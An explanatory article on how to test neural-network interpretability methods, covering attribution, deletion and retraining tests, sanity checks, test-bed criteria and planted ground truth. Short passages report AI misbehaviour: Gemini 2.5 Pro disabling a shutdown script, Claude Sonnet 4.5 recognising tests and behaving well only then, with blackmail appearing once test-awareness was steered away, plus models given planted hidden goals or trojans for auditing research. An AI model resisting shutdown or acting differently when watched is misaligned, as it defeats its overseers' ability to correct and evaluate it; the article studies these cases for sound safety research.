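# Choosing domains and test-beds to evaluate neural network interpretability methods

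## What does it mean to test an interpretability method?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the steps the trained network uses to turn an X-ray into a diagnosis, and they usually do not know what those steps are. An interpretability method produces claims about those steps, such as which parts of an input the network responds to or how its internal components compute the output. Testing the method means finding out whether its claims are true of the network.

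Testing an interpretability method is harder than testing a network. Researchers can check a network's pneumonia diagnoses against confirmed ones, but they usually have no list of correct explanations to check a method against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan et al., 2018) points out that a researcher who already knew what mattered to the model would have no need to estimate it. The way a person would do the task is a poor substitute for a correct explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) cites a small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), which a person might do with simple carries. The network had learned a procedure built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

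### What the methods produce

Attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its importance to one output. Drawn over an image or a signal, the scores form a saliency map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey dozens of these methods, among them five in wide use:

- Gradients measure how much the output changes when each input value changes very slightly.
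- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and scales the sum by the difference between the two.
- Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps in a late layer of an image network, which yields a coarse map of the regions that raise the score for a class.
- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each and fits a simple linear model to the results.
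- SHAP approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory that divides a prediction among the features according to what each one adds to different combinations of the others.

These methods can disagree even on a function of one variable. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to about 0.993 at x = 1, and Integrated Gradients attributes all of that rise to the single feature. The gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, because the curve has flattened out by then. Both numbers are correct, but Integrated Gradients measures the total change from the baseline, while the gradient measures the effect of a small change at x = 1. A test that rewards one quantity will therefore penalise a method that computes the other.

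Other methods produce claims about the network's internal activations, the numbers its components pass on as they process an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from those activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A circuit is a subset of components that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary.

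Each kind of claim can be wrong in a different way. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, so a probe may find information that the network carries but never uses. A sparse autoencoder may leave out information that the network uses. When researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

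### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between faithfulness, which is how well an explanation fits the network, and plausibility, which is how well it fits what a person expects. They criticize researchers for often measuring one while claiming the other.

Suppose one hospital places a small marker in the corner of its X-ray films and treats far more pneumonia patients than the other hospitals in the training data. A network can then score well by detecting the marker. Shortcuts of this kind are a known worry in medical imaging. If the network does rely on the marker, a faithful saliency map will highlight the corner of the film, and a doctor will probably conclude that the method is broken. A map that highlights the cloudy patch in the lung would look right to the same doctor, but it would misrepresent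 what the network uses. This false map is more dangerous because it encourages trust in a network that may fail at the next hospital.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people would already have to understand the network to recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it. They extend this conclusion to studies that measure how well people perform when given explanations. As a counter-example, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the explanations reflected how the network worked. This kind of usefulness is worth measuring, but separately from faithfulness.

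They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the network loses something, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more practical to ask how faithful a method is for particular networks, tasks and inputs.

### The parts of a test-bed

Answering that question requires a test-bed, which has five parts: a dataset, a task, a trained network, a reference answer and a score. In the pneumonia case, the dataset is the collection of films and the task is to label each film as pneumonia or not. The network is one set of trained weights, since a second training run on the same films might produce a network that ignores the marker. The reference answer specifies what a correct map should highlight. The score is a numerical measure of how closely the map matches the reference answer.

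The reference answer is the difficult part, and researchers have three ways to get one.

Researchers can plant a signal at a known place in artificial data, train a network on the data and check whether the method finds the signal. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that this assumes the network uses all of the planted signal and nothing else, when part of the signal may be enough for the task and the background may also help. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers that addresses part of this objection. Researchers insert known words as shortcuts, verify that the trained network relies on them, and only then check whether the method ranks those words near the top. Researchers can also compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, so that they know the whole computation,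 but it is uncertain whether a method that succeeds on such a network will succeed on one trained in the ordinary way.

Researchers can compare explanations with expert annotations. Radiologists outline the diseased area in a scan, or readers mark the words that justify a label, and the score measures the overlap with the explanation. These annotations show which evidence experts consider relevant, but nobody knows whether the network uses the same evidence. If it relies on a hospital marker in the scan instead, a map that correctly highlights the marker scores zero.

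Or they can intervene on the network by changing an input or an activation and observing the effect on the output. In patching, for example, a researcher runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is", copies an activation from that run into a run on "the capital of France is", and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. This gives evidence about cause and doesn't depend on human opinion. Sharkey and colleagues note that it gives no information about whatever the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. An intervention can also push the network into a state that never arose in training, where its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

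### The deletion test

The commonest intervention on inputs is the deletion test: remove parts of the input in order of their attribution score and measure how the output changes. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set it out for images. The steps are these:

1. Run the network on the input and record its output for the class in question, f(x₀).
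2. Rank the parts of the input by attribution score.
3. Overwrite the highest-ranked part with something uninformative, such as random values, and record the new output, f(x₁).
4. Continue down the ranking for L steps, leaving the earlier parts overwritten.
5. Average the drops in output:

A = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

The researcher then averages A over all images in the dataset. If the most relevant parts are removed first, a good ranking makes the output drop sharply early on, so A is large. The same formula also works with the least relevant parts removed first, but A should then be small, because a good ranking leaves the output almost intact until late. Turbé and colleagues test both orders on time series, because a method may identify the most important moments of a signal well but the unimportant ones poorly.

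Suppose a network has five input features and outputs 0.90. Removing feature A lowers the output by 0.40, B by 0.25, C by 0.10, D by 0.07 and E by 0.03, regardless of which other features have been removed. An attribution method ranks the features correctly, from A down to E.

| Step | Most relevant first: removed | Output | Least relevant first: removed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.90 | nothing | 0.90 |
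| 1 | A | 0.50 | E | 0.87 |
| 2 | B | 0.25 | D | 0.80 |
| 3 | C | 0.15 | C | 0.70 |
| 4 | D | 0.08 | B | 0.45 |
| 5 | E | 0.05 | A | 0.05 |

With the most relevant first, the drops are 0, 0.40, 0.65, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.85, which average 0.58. With the least relevant first, the average is 0.27, so the method's ranking beats its reverse by 0.31. Another method might swap A and D and rank the features D, B, C, A, E. This ranking averages 0.41, slightly worse than its reverse, which averages 0.44. A random order would average 0.425.

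Each feature in this example contributes independently, which makes the example easier to test than a real network. If two features carry the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both will seem unimportant unless the test removes them together.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, overwriting 100 small squares per image, or about 16% of its area. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, outperformed gradients and a third method on all three collections. (Sebastian Bach, one of the paper's authors, had helped to introduce it.) Gradient maps beat a random ordering on MIT Places, at least in the early steps, but did worse than random on SUN397, although the network was the same. Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the SUN397 images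 lying further from the network's training data.

### Retraining after deletion

An image with a hundred squares of noise is unlike anything in the training data, so when the network's output falls, the cause may be the loss of important evidence or the unfamiliarity of the image. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still held most of the useful information, and the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on images like them.

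Hooker and colleagues' remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), is to retrain the network after deleting pixels. The researcher deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on the modified images, and measures their accuracy. A better attribution method should cause a larger drop. Hooker and colleagues also used an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, to test the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features first. Without retraining, deleting the top-ranked features quickly lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone. When they applied ROAR to real photographs, gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random, and only some methods that combine many noisy estimates clearly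 did.

The drawback of this remedy, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different network from the one that the method explained. Turbé and colleagues add that a network trained on damaged data may not use the same features as the original, so the accuracy after retraining reflects how much information about the label is left in the dataset. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution for images, makes the same criticism. In the pneumonia case, a faithful map would lead to the deletion of the marker, but the new network would learn to use the lungs instead, and its accuracy might hardly fall. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

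Song, Cha and Seo tested the criticism in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, with full results in a 2026 version) by blurring attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about how the network works. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. The likely reason is that blurring makes ROAR delete solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than deleting scattered dots. On a set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% when half of each image was deleted as random pixels, but 28% when half was deleted as one random rectangle. A high ROAR score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the maps being compared have a similar texture.

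Turbé and colleagues avoid retraining by damaging a random share of each batch of examples during the original training. Deletion then produces inputs similar to those the network saw in training, so researchers can run the test on the same network they are explaining. This requires control over the training, so the method can't be used on a network that somebody else has already trained.

### Scrambling the weights

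An easier check needs no reference answer. If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made a map for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random values one layer at a time, starting from the output, and remade the map for the same image after each layer. They also trained a network to memorise shuffled training labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

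"Changed" needs a number, and the usual one is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the n items from highest to lowest in each of the two lists, take the difference d between each item's two ranks, and compute:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The formula holds when there are no ties. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they have no consistent relation. For example, suppose an image is cut into four regions, and the trained network's map ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4. After scrambling, the same regions rank 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares sum to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The map has barely changed although the network no longer works, which counts against the method. If the order had reversed completely, the squares would sum to 20 and ρ would be −1.

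Gradients and Grad-CAM passed in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. When the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, the maps still resembled the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost immediately.

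The check is still in use. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier. But the check's results also depend on the test-bed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed on these images. Passing also proves little, because a method that returned a different meaningless pattern for every set of weights would pass. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient.

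Rank correlation can also compare whole explanations and whole tests. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues, in which the method ranked first by one faithfulness score was often ranked last by another. When a test compares only a few methods, high correlations can easily arise by chance. Four methods can be ranked in 24 different orders, and four of those orders have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any given ranking, so two unrelated tests have a one in six chance of agreeing that well.

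## What makes a good test-bed?

Researchers learn little from a deletion test or a scrambling check on a poor test-bed. Eight criteria help tell good test-beds from poor ones, but few test-beds satisfy all eight because some of the criteria conflict.

### The reference answer

The reference answer should be independent of the method under test, or the test becomes circular. Circular tests often score a method on the same quantity it was trained to minimise. For instance, a sparse autoencoder's low reproduction error shows that the training worked, but not whether the features mean anything. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team regrets having measured its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders this way. The team could reduce the error but couldn't say what a lower, still non-zero error meant for anyone who wanted to use the method.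 Human annotations can also make a test circular. A radiologist who sees a saliency map before outlining the diseased area may outline whatever the map highlights.

There should also be evidence that the network uses the feature named as the correct answer. If changing that feature doesn't change the output, researchers should doubt the answer. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that responded to the sentiment of a text. When other researchers later switched it off, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. A test-bed that named this neuron as the correct answer would have rewarded methods for finding a unit the network barely needed to detect sentiment.

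In the pneumonia case, a researcher can paste the hospital marker onto X-rays of healthy lungs and erase it from X-rays of diseased ones. If the predictions change, the marker belongs in the reference answer. If they don't, the researcher should also remove any other clue to the hospital, such as the style of the X-ray's border, before ruling out the marker.

### Telling methods apart

A test-bed should be hard enough to separate good methods from bad ones, but not so hard that every method scores zero. Almost any attribution method will find a bright square on a black background, so that task is too easy to rank them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher, reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding the field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker measures to see any progress.

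The gap between two methods also has to be larger than the noise. If a method gives the right answer in a share p of n independent cases, the standard error of that share is:

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Suppose one method is right in 70 of 100 cases and another in 75 of a different 100. Their standard errors are 4.6 and 4.3 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.3²) = 6.3 points, so the five-point gap could easily be luck. With 1,000 cases each, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.0 points, and the same gap is hard to attribute to luck.

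A good test-bed also needs simple and random baselines. A random ranking shows what a method would score by chance, and an edge detector shows what it would score without looking at the network. Morcos and Leavitt explain that the edge detector matters for images because gradient methods naturally emphasise edges and people's eyes go to edges, so a map can look right whatever the network is doing. For tests with human users, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) adds explanations produced by other people as a baseline.

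A good test-bed includes simple baselines, because they are sometimes enough to explain a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind researchers investigated why the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it could not reconcile finishing the problems with allowing the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Without such a baseline, researchers could have credited a far more elaborate method with the discovery. A comparison is less convincing if it tests a new method only against similar ones, or if the new method is carefully tuned while the baselines keep their default settings.

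Holding some cases back helps keep tuning from inflating a method's score. Most methods have settings, such as the baseline image for Integrated Gradients or the number of altered copies for LIME, and researchers keep the settings that score best. If they try 20 useless variants, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to beat a random ranking, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the settings on one group of cases and reporting the score on another. If a paper reports one winning setting without saying which cases were used to choose it, the score is probably too high.

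### Reaching beyond one network

A test-bed should resemble the setting in which people will use the method, in more than subject matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that preventing medical errors at the bedside may have similar needs to moderating posts on social media, since both involve a quick decision about a single case. A scientist looking for general patterns in a large biological dataset has a different problem, and may have days to study an explanation. If so, results from a test with hospital data might apply better to content moderation than to medical research. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these similarities as hypotheses, and list the user's expertise as another factor to check.

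One warning sign is that researchers chose the task because their methods already worked on it. Sharkey and colleagues compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

A method should also be tested on more than one trained network. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce networks that compute the same outputs in different ways internally. Morcos and Leavitt point out that whether a method should give the same explanation for both networks depends on its purpose. Someone who cares only about inputs and outputs wants identical explanations, while someone studying the internal layers wants explanations that reflect the difference. Tests on a single network can't show which of these a method provides. This problem is easy to miss when a paper reports results on thousands of test images, because all of them may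 have been run on the same network.

Finally, other people should have the resources to run the test and be able to obtain its data. Sharkey and colleagues use the biologists' term "model organism" for a network that many researchers study in common, and want such networks to be open, cheap, representative and available from several training runs. The most realistic tests usually don't meet this requirement. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), researchers in language processing rarely test explanations in a real application, because such tests take a long time and are specific to that application. If nobody outside the original group has rerun a test, the reason is often a lack of resources or access.

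### Control against realism

The criteria conflict most sharply when researchers want both a known answer and a realistic setting. Two tests on language models illustrate the problem.

In the first, which Google DeepMind's team credits to Marks and colleagues, researchers gave a model a hidden goal through extra training, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. In the second, Anthropic was testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour before release, and the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations, from a pair of prompts, one implying a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

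| Criterion | Model with a planted goal | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Known, since researchers chose the goal | Unknown: nobody has the true rate for a model that believes no one is testing it |
| Likeness to intended use | Artificial goal and artificial training | A commercial model shortly before release |
| Several networks | Researchers can plant other goals in other models | One model |
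| Open access | Others can repeat the procedure on open models | Only Anthropic can inspect the weights |

Because the goal was planted, researchers can check whether they have found it, but the artificial set-up can also make it too easy to find. The researchers looking for the goal had a training dataset that included some plainly suspicious documents, so, as Google DeepMind's team notes, some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. That might not work on a model that had acquired a goal by accident. The audit has no such artificial clue, but its result is harder to interpret because the steering vector might contain some concept related to misbehaviour and so cause the behaviour it seemed to uncover. The team doubts that this happened but has no known answer to check against.

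Other criteria conflict too. Large commercial models most resemble the setting where the methods are meant to be used, but few laboratories can afford to train one several times, so most need more funding or a smaller model. Publishing a dataset lets others repeat the test, but it also lets them tune their methods to the published cases. A test-bed's designers can guard against this by keeping a small set of cases private.

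### Earlier calls for better tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that the usual ways of evaluating interpretability relied on people recognising it when they saw it. They sorted evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task with the explanations, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without expertise, a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation.
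- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure in place of people, such as how few features a model uses.

The first level gives the strongest evidence that an explanation helps with its intended task, and costs the most. The third suits immature methods, experiments that would be unethical with people, and kinds of model that human studies have already shown to be understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels to inform one another, so that a formal measure would reflect performance in real settings.

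They also proposed a way to learn which tasks have similar needs. It starts with a matrix M that has a row for each real task i, a column for each method j, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. Factoring the matrix gives a short list of numbers uᵢ for each task and vⱼ for each method, so that Mᵢⱼ ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ. Tasks with similar lists need similar explanations, and the product predicts how well a method would do on a task where nobody has tried it. Filling in the matrix again takes a lot of work, because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

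The meaning of the third level, "functionally-grounded" evaluation, has since shifted. It originally meant using a formal measure as a proxy for human understanding, so a model with few features may score well without anyone checking an explanation against a network. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* uses the term for tests of how well an explanation reflects the model, which is close to faithfulness.

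In 2020 Morcos and Leavitt argued that many of the claims researchers test were too vague to falsify, and showed how to strengthen one in stages. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is not falsifiable, because nobody can say what would count against it. Predicting that such neurons exist is falsifiable, but finding them proves little. A better prediction is that switching them off will lower accuracy. The strongest version specifies the feature and a rival explanation. If single neurons that respond to curves matter, switching them off should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network instead spreads the feature across many neurons, removing the combined direction should lower accuracy more. Testing this requires labelled round objects and a way to remove both single neurons and directions,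 so the hypothesis determines much of the test-bed's design.

Morcos and Leavitt also wanted researchers to check whether explanations help people when that is the explanations' stated purpose. They cite one study in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's behaviour, and another in which the maps helped only a little.

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, complained in 2023 that in most papers researchers still invented their own tests, which let them pick measures that flattered their methods. He looked at the four papers with "interpretability" in the title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and judged that none tied its evaluation to anything of practical value, though this is a small sample chosen by title alone. He also objected to methods demonstrated only on toy problems, such as small networks reading handwritten digits, unless there was a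 realistic path to using them on larger networks.

Casper and colleagues built a test-bed using trojans, hidden triggers that researchers plant in a network so that it gives a chosen wrong output. People saw images that an interpretability method had generated from the network, then tried to pick out the trigger in a multiple-choice test. A trigger need not appear in any dataset, so nobody could find it just by reviewing the network's mistakes. The researchers tried nine methods on 12 trojans. Several did poorly, and even the better ones led people to the right answer less than half the time on average. The test could therefore distinguish better methods from worse ones and still had room to measure improvement, although its triggers were artificial.

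### The dispute over proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's team has taken the demand for practical tests further. It once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now judges most of its work by what that work achieves. The researchers start from a distant goal, or "North Star", such as stopping future AI models from behaving differently during tests. Since they can't study future models, they choose a proxy task on a current one, such as suppressing test-dependent behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They try simple methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. Their proxy stands in for a future problem, not for human judges as in Doshi-Velez and Kim.

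The best argument for testing interpretability methods on practical tasks is that researchers easily fool themselves. An explanation can feel illuminating and still be wrong, and failure on a task exposes the error. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that his team learned little from half a year of improving reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders. Testing on practical tasks soon showed where the method was useful and where it did worse than simple probes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives an example from outside Nanda's team of how far simpler methods can go. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users too much, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it through training and prompts. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of the model's internals played a part.

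This side would build test-beds from current large models with worrying behaviour and score each method by whether it predicts, detects or changes that behaviour. Google DeepMind's team accepts planted goals for specific tasks but distrusts toy models and small language models for open-ended exploration, because their quirks may not generalise.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, makes the opposing argument that improving a chosen measure is different from understanding a model. A method can improve the measure without teaching anyone how the model works, and a real discovery may not beat a simple baseline on any task. If researchers continue only the projects that beat the baselines, improving the measure gradually replaces understanding as the goal. The post offers no data on whether this has happened, but the Sonnet 4.5 work includes a small example of two measures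 disagreeing. Several steering vectors stopped the model from saying it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail, as another vector did. A researcher who scored only the model's remarks about tests would have rated them all as successes.

Gao makes the stronger case for understanding. An honest model and one that is hiding its aims may behave identically in every available test, and then only knowledge of their internals could distinguish them. Knowing why a safety technique works should also help researchers predict when it will stop working, including on future models very unlike today's. Gao compares this to finding a bug with a debugger, which shows the program's state directly, rather than printing a few values and guessing.

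Gao's preferred test-beds are small networks that researchers might understand completely. In one test, researchers replace a feature's activations with values predicted from a written explanation and check whether the model still performs well. In another, they switch off everything outside a claimed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. OpenAI's researchers trained networks to have few connections and explained simple behaviours with about half a dozen internal channels and neurons. A well-known 2022 circuit for a behaviour of similar complexity, in an ordinary language model, had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The comparison somewhat favours the new work, as Gao acknowledges, because the researchers built the new networks to be easy to interpret.

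A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could keep all the details of a large AI system in mind, and added that networks can compensate for damaged parts, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Much of the disagreement is about whether results from small networks will ever scale, and how soon they must. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, while Gao accepts a longer wait and more risk.

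### Can one test-bed serve both aims?

The two sides agree more on what counts as evidence. Google DeepMind's team accepts predictions about the model as proxy tasks, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations of a network to be causal and falsifiable. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025), a reply to both camps, proposes tasks that no one could do well without learning something about the network's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions.

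A model with a planted goal could therefore serve both sides if researchers reported two separate scores. The first would record whether a method found the goal. The second would measure how well the method's users predicted, before seeing any results, the effects of specific changes to the activations on the model's behaviour in new situations. A text search through the training documents might find the goal but would help little with these predictions. Researchers using a circuit might predict the effects well but still take longer to find the goal than if they had asked the model a few clever questions.

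This arrangement has limits. A second AI system might learn to predict interventions accurately while its users understand nothing, so *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* also proposes forcing the system to express what it learns through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The second score is hard to obtain on commercial models because few outsiders can alter their activations. Success on a practical task would mean little for Gao's smallest networks, which have no dangerous behaviour to fix.

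A shared test-bed also cannot guarantee that its tasks stay relevant. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the Google DeepMind proposal, objects that the proposal gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy task no longer reflects the real goal. The Google DeepMind team does recommend looking for such failures, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying. It would score perfectly on a benchmark made up of those models, but miss a model that lied without writing about it. New kinds of cases can expose this failure, but researchers have to think of including them.

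## Can the right answer be built into the test?

Researchers can decide a test-bed's reference answer in advance by planting it in the data, in the network's weights or in the behaviour of a language model. They then know what they planted, but the network may not work the way they intended.

### A known region in the data

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests attribution methods on computer-generated pictures of simple solid objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers a question about each picture, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The surface gives no clue to the answer, and the software that drew the picture records which pixels belong to the sphere, so those are the pixels an attribution method should highlight. Each picture holds three to ten objects, and the correct pixels change when the question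 is about a different object, so a method that highlights every object regardless of the question will do badly.

The test had four steps:

1. Train a network on the original CLEVR collection, which has 70,000 training pictures and about 700,000 questions.
2. Draw 10,000 new pictures with 39,761 questions about a single object each, and record the pixels of that object. The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly.
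3. Run each attribution method on the questions the network got right.
4. Compare each map with the recorded pixels.

The comparison used two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of all attribution that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's top K pixels that lie on the target, where K is the number of pixels in the target. If the target covers 100 pixels and 70 of the 100 highest-scoring pixels lie on it, rank accuracy is 0.70.

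| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

These results nearly reverse those of the scrambling check, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that scrambling or retraining a network changes it too much to test explanations of the original. The two tests may also measure different things. Grad-CAM's low score here is partly due to its coarse map, which spills over the edges of small objects. Its rank accuracy more than triples when the targets are large.

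The tuning also favoured some methods. The researchers tried many settings for each method and reported the best result, using the same questions to choose the settings and to score the method. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the pictures' average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the black baseline its inventors had used. Somebody explaining an ordinary network has no recorded pixels to guide that choice. Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the study, had also helped to introduce the winning method. However, when the researchers applied the same settings to 100,000 harder questions about the same pictures, the order of the methods hardly changed.

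For those harder questions, the designer still has to decide what the reference answer includes, because it is unclear which objects a correct map should highlight when a question compares several. Arras and colleagues therefore used several reference answers, ranging from only the objects the question singles out to every object considered in reaching the answer. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation had a mass accuracy of 0.82 with the narrow reference answer and 0.91 with the broad one.

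### The same idea in time series

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) planted signals in artificial time series, each with 50 features recorded at 50 moments. They generated random background values, chose a block of features and moments, then added 1 to every value in the block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They made 70 datasets by varying the block layout and using seven kinds of background.

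They trained four kinds of network and reported results for those with more than 95% accuracy. Then they replaced the values that each attribution method ranked highest with new samples from the background process. Because they had written that process, the replacements looked like ordinary background, which avoids much of the unfamiliarity that the deletion test introduces in photographs. They measured how much accuracy fell, as well as precision (the share of highlighted values that belong to the planted block) and recall (the share of the block that the method highlights).

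Most methods found the right moments but not the right features. If only one feature mattered at some moment, the map tended to highlight all 50. The methods often did little better than a random ranking. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. When the researchers gave the same data to an image network, the maps became fairly accurate.

Ismail and colleagues then scored moments and features separately and multiplied the two scores. This raised the combined precision and recall score for gradients from 0.33 to 0.40 on one layout and from 0.23 to 0.34 on a layout with a moving block, both still far below the maximum of 1.

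The two kinds of measurement also disagreed. The methods whose deletions lowered accuracy fastest usually had the lowest precision and recall. Either the deletion test gave good scores to bad maps, or the planted block poorly described what the networks used.

### What the network learned instead

A short calculation shows how little of the block a network may need. Suppose the background is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each value in the block then averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A network that averages n of these values and checks the sign has an accuracy of:

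accuracy = Φ(√n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One value gives 84%, four give 97.7% and nine give 99.9%. The larger blocks contain more than 875 values. A network could therefore be almost perfect while using about 1% of the block, and a completely faithful map of that network would have a recall of about 1%.

This also happens with trained networks. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made images with predictive objects both in the centre and near the edge. Their network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects near the edge. A researcher who took all the predictive objects as the reference answer would have wrongly marked down a method that ignored the centre. The underlying problem is that many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

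Designers can prevent a network from relying on some unintended cues. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds drawn from the same distribution for every class, so the background cannot help to predict the label. But a network might still recognise a square by its corners alone.

A designer can also add a shortcut by accident. In *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating synthetic time series, Baer (2026) warns that the classes may differ in their overall statistics as well as in the planted feature. Suppose one class contains a bump that adds 2 to 30 of 100 moments, while the other contains a wave that averages zero. If the designer then shifts every series to a mean of zero, the bump pulls the other 70 moments down by 0.6. A network can now identify the class from the supposedly empty background, and a faithful map will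 highlight moments that the reference answer marks as irrelevant.

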